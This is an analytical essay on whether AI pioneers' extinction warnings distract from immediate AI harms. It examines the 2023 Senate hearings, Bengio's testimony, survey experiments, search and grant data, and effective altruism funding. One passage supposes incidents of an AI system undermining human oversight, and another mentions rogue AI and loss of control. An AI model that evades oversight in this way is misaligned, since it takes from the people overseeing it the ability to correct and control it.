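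In March 2026 the host of SuperDataScience asked Cho how different the world would be in some years or decades. He said he thought about it but had "no clue". He said colleagues such as Bengio and LeCun had grown up on science fiction, while he hardly reads it.

Cho then made a tentative forecast anyway. He told SuperDataScience that changes look dramatic in advance but not in hindsight, so he doubted that people in ten years would feel they were living in a completely new world. Earlier in the conversation, when discussing research directions, he had said he had been wrong many times. The forecast is nearly impossible to check, because people can get used to almost anything. Even if he is right about how the changes will feel, AI could still transform the economy or become much more dangerous.

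### Authority that does not rest on one person

If no individual deserves much deference on extinction risk, a group that shows its reasoning might deserve more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the best-known attempt at this. A large international panel wrote it, and its references range from Bengio's own work on catastrophic risk to a paper that treats talk of existential risk as a form of AI hype. Readers can use those references to check the report's claims, which they can't do with a signed statement.

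But Bengio chaired the panel, so a sceptic could say that the report still relies on a hero scientist, just as an open letter does when his name heads the signatories. The criticism has some force, since a chair can influence what a report emphasises and a famous one attracts attention to it. But Bengio's role does not weaken the report's evidence, and his co-authors can disagree with him in a way that the readers of an open letter cannot.

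*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies even less on individual fame. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It involved 272 experts from many countries, and its many authors include people at a bank and at a centre for research on human error and safety. Experts in a Delphi study usually answer anonymously, so that nobody defers to a colleague just for being famous. The method cannot remove mistakes that nearly all the experts share.

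Incidents can provide evidence on the pioneers' dispute that doesn't depend on any pioneer's authority. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributed the alarm of September 2026 to a series of incidents as well as to researchers' warnings. If an AI system undermined human oversight even though nobody had given it a drive to dominate, that would count against LeCun's argument, whoever reported it. But estimating the probability of extinction from a few such cases would still require the kind of judgement that Cho called subjective.

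## Whether warnings from famous scientists crowd out other AI problems

Cho's fourth premise is that Hinton's and Bengio's warnings of extinction cause harm by taking attention away from what AI is already doing, such as producing biased results and eliminating jobs. The two could have more influence than their expertise justifies without causing this harm.

Cho's phrase "sucking the air out of the room" suggests that warnings from famous scientists reduce the absolute amount of attention that present AI problems get. This is plausible, because a Senate committee has limited hours and people tend to look where others are looking. But the total amount of attention AI gets isn't fixed. Suppose a committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, 8 of them on immediate harms, and after a famous scientist's warning it spends 20 hours, 12 of them on immediate harms. The share spent on immediate harms has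 fallen from 80% to 60%, but the time has risen by half. An absolute decline in attention is harder to show than a smaller share.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Cho's main example was the hearing on 16 May 2023. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at NYU known for criticising current AI. Cho told VentureBeat that he found "not a single potential proposal or discussion" on what to do about AI's immediate harms or benefits. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that he was wrong about the harms and mostly right about the benefits.

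All three witnesses made proposals that would apply to existing systems. Montgomery wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, a requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and mandatory impact assessments that include bias tests. Marcus wanted a safety review before companies release a system to 100 million people, an agency with the power to recall products, and tight rules on medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots. Altman supported independent audits, labels on AI-generated images, and a right for users to keep their data out of training. Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting anyone harmed by AI sue the company responsible.

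Altman's proposal to license the most capable models fits Cho's complaint better. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for models as they approach AGI, not for what models could do at the time.

The speakers praised AI's benefits, including new drugs and a tool that helps visually impaired people find their way around, but said little about how to increase them. Altman came closest when he offered to work with speakers of less common languages, as OpenAI had done with the government of Iceland. Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned that health care companies in Nashville were interested in predicting diagnoses, but she soon moved on to privacy and songwriters' copyright. Nobody proposed anything like the fairer health care system Cho had in mind.

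Cho also complained that Altman "couldn't even give a single proposal" on military AI after Senator Lindsey Graham raised it. This is nearly right, though Altman did in effect endorse a ban on drones that select their own targets. Graham had used most of his time on liability and licensing, and he gave Altman one minute to explain how AI could change warfare. Altman said the subject was far outside his expertise. When Graham asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target, Altman replied, "I think we shouldn't allow that," and when Graham asked whether it was possible, he said "Sure." He gave no details, and nobody asked for any. Wallin (2023), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, called it a "brief exchange".

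These subjects got little time, but not because the hearing dwelt on extinction. Near the end, Marcus observed that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman said they had been right to spend most of the time on current risks. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Senator John Kennedy did ask the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, but he then demanded two or three specific reforms. His question produced some of the most concrete proposals of the day, including Marcus's safety review.

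The senators kept returning to social media, which they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time. Elections, copyright, children's safety and legal liability took up much of the nearly three-hour hearing, so if health care was crowded out, it was mainly by other present-day problems. Nobody mentioned Hinton or Bengio, and the Statement on AI Risk came out two weeks later. The hearing is therefore a poor example of famous scientists crowding out other subjects.

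### Bengio's testimony in July

Cho would have had a better example a few weeks after his interview, when the same subcommittee heard from Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on 25 July. According to the transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal introduced Bengio as "one of the godfathers of AI" and joked that listing all his awards would take the rest of the afternoon. Blumenthal also said that however much he told people about AI's benefits, they were gripped by the image of a machine out of control. Cho had made a very similar point when he remarked that doom makes a great story.

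Bengio also used his reputation. The first sentence of his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) mentioned the Turing Award he had shared with Hinton and LeCun. He then said all three now thought human-level AI might be only a few years to a couple of decades away. LeCun agreed with him about the timing but not about the danger, so a senator who remembered only that three prizewinners had changed their minds would have been misled about LeCun's view of the danger.

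Bengio's testimony did cover immediate harms, however. He described three main dangers: people deliberately using AI to do harm, AI tools causing harm by accident, and humans losing control of AI. His example of accidental harm was a lending program biased against people of colour. His proposals included labelling AI-generated content and requiring people to prove their identity in person before opening a social media account.

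Bengio also argued that both kinds of problem can arise because developers cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, just as the parties to a contract cannot foresee every loophole. He said this already causes harm when a vision system recognises Black people's faces poorly, and could become catastrophic as systems grow more capable. If he is right, some research would help with both problems, but they would still compete for money. Bengio wanted investment on the scale of the space programme, including secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. Those laboratories would do little for someone refused a loan by a biased program.

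The hearing did give extinction more time than the one in May. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, called the focus on existential risk "surprising". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the "substantive discussion" of the subject but added that participants also talked about privacy, misinformation and jobs. Blumenthal's first question was about threats to the 2024 election. His press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, also put election security first. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security.

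The choice of witnesses probably explains much of the change, since all three were worried about losing control of AI. Fame may have helped Bengio get his invitation, which is one way a hero story could influence what legislators discuss. But Amodei and Russell raised the same danger without having won a Turing Award. Between the two hearings, Blumenthal and Hawley had also introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies by denying those companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms. The warnings that spring had not stopped the two senators from working on harms that people already suffer.

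### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis most directly, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All participants were American except half of those in Study 2, who were British. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data.

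The researchers assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risk, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

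The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
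| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four of the p-values would, on average, fall below 0.05 by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards.

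Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly significant. The other is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Cho's supporters could fairly cite it, but in Study 3, which had more participants, perceived impact rose slightly, though not significantly. Study 3 also had no British participants, and everyone in it rated all the statements instead of one of each kind. Even so, with this many tests, chance is the simplest explanation for the fall.

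Participants in every group, including those who saw headlines about extinction, also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The study's title slightly overstates these results. Finding no consistent fall does not show that there is no effect, and five headlines cannot reproduce months of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between extinction and bias, since they could give both high scores. Cho was complaining about people who do have to choose, such as a newspaper editor with one front page or a senator with seven minutes for questions. Hoes and Gilardi measured the public's beliefs, not how legislators spend their time or how newspapers use their space.

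The experiments also did not test whether famous scientists make the distraction worse, because the headlines varied in subject and not in who gave the warning. A study could test this by showing people the same warning attributed to Hinton, an unknown researcher or no one, then asking them to divide a fixed research budget between extinction and immediate harms. If Cho is right, the people who see Hinton's name should allocate the least to immediate harms.

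### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Institutions' actions after the warnings of spring 2023 are also evidence, though weaker. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, elections, workers' rights and privacy. Legislators were still interested in immediate harms, though few bills become law.

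The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits Cho's view better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but the summit got the publicity.

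In a simple statistical model of Google searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches normally vary) in interest in existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright. It was also associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most of the subjects and people in the model, the estimate was too close to zero to indicate an effect in either direction.

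Even the result for copyright is doubtful. Searches for copyright were higher after the spring of 2023 than before, so the model implies only that they would have risen more without the talk of extinction. The model also assumes that no hidden cause affected both subjects, but a big lawsuit or a popular new chatbot could easily have done so.

Grants also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, about four times as much per year as its five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so they may have decided on some of this money before the warnings, but the funding is hard to reconcile with a sudden loss of support.

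### Hinton, Gebru and the press

The press did give the pioneers special treatment. On 3 May 2023, two days after news of Hinton's departure from Google, *Fortune* ran O'Brien's Associated Press story *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. The next day Claims Journal (2023), an insurance trade publication, ran an Associated Press story with the same opening. It called Hinton the "so-called Godfather of AI" and introduced Bengio as his co-winner of "the top computer science prize". When many outlets run one agency's story, readers can easily think that many journalists independently chose whom to quote. But the story's first sentence also reported that the scientists disagreed about what the dangers were, which is unusual in writing about heroes.

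Some critics complained instead that praise for Hinton overshadowed people who had warned about AI earlier. Their main example was Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models, and left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the paper. Hinton left more than two years later, on good terms and to far more acclaim.

This complaint is about which critics get a hearing, and more coverage of Gebru would largely answer it. A different list of names would not satisfy Cho, here or in the case of Schmidhuber's complaint about credit. But this complaint overlaps with Cho's, because Gebru's warnings were mostly about immediate harms. If journalists had treated her as they treated Hinton, her fame would have drawn attention to the problems Cho thought people were neglecting. That suggests the problem is less hero stories themselves than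 which heroes the press chooses.

A critic can also be overshadowed without losing any attention. In the same model of Google searches, interest in existential risk was associated with a slight rise in searches for Gebru, too small to distinguish from no effect. Several other critics who focus on immediate harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings than before.

### Effective altruism's money

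Cho gave VentureBeat a second explanation for the talk of extinction, saying that the effective altruism movement was "actually driving the whole thing". The funding behind the Statement on AI Risk gives this claim some support. According to an editor's note in *Top AI researcher dismisses AI ‘extinction’ fears, challenges ‘hero scientist’ narrative*, the Center for AI Safety said it received over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, prominent donors in the movement.

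The movement's donors largely paid for the organisation that collected the signatures, but this does not show that they created the signatories' opinions. The Ford Foundation paid for much of the work on biased algorithms, and few people would conclude that it invented the concern about bias. Donors can decide which worries get an office, a press release and staff to telephone famous scientists, but Hinton gave his warning to the *New York Times* four weeks before the Statement came out.

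Cho's two explanations are also in tension. If donors drive the debate, the famous scientists are mainly the donors' best publicity, and ending hero worship would change little because the donors could pay to spread their message in other ways. The donors matter less if the scientists' fame drives the debate. The most likely account combines the two, with donors paying for an organisation that put the most famous names it could find at the top of its list.

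### Which AI problems move the public

Public concern is an imperfect guide to what governments do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out that when the public does not care much about an issue, officials and interest groups largely decide it. In their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. At that time, warnings from famous scientists could have influenced policy through a few officials without changing public opinion, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would not have detected that influence.

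The warnings also did little to interest the public in rules for AI. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the Statement on AI Risk and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. More than two years of prominent warnings about extinction therefore did not prevent an immediate harm from getting the public's attention, though it might have done so sooner without them.

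The same researchers tested which messages about AI make people willing to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, this format forces people to choose between messages, but it measures how persuasive a message is, not whether it distracts from others.

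The result was unwelcome to the researchers, who take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand action on it. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead, and use the support they gain to press for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Warnings about extinction would then depend on attention to immediate harms instead of competing with it. But rules written mainly to prevent a catastrophe might do little for people who lost their jobs, even if concern about job losses helped win support for those rules.
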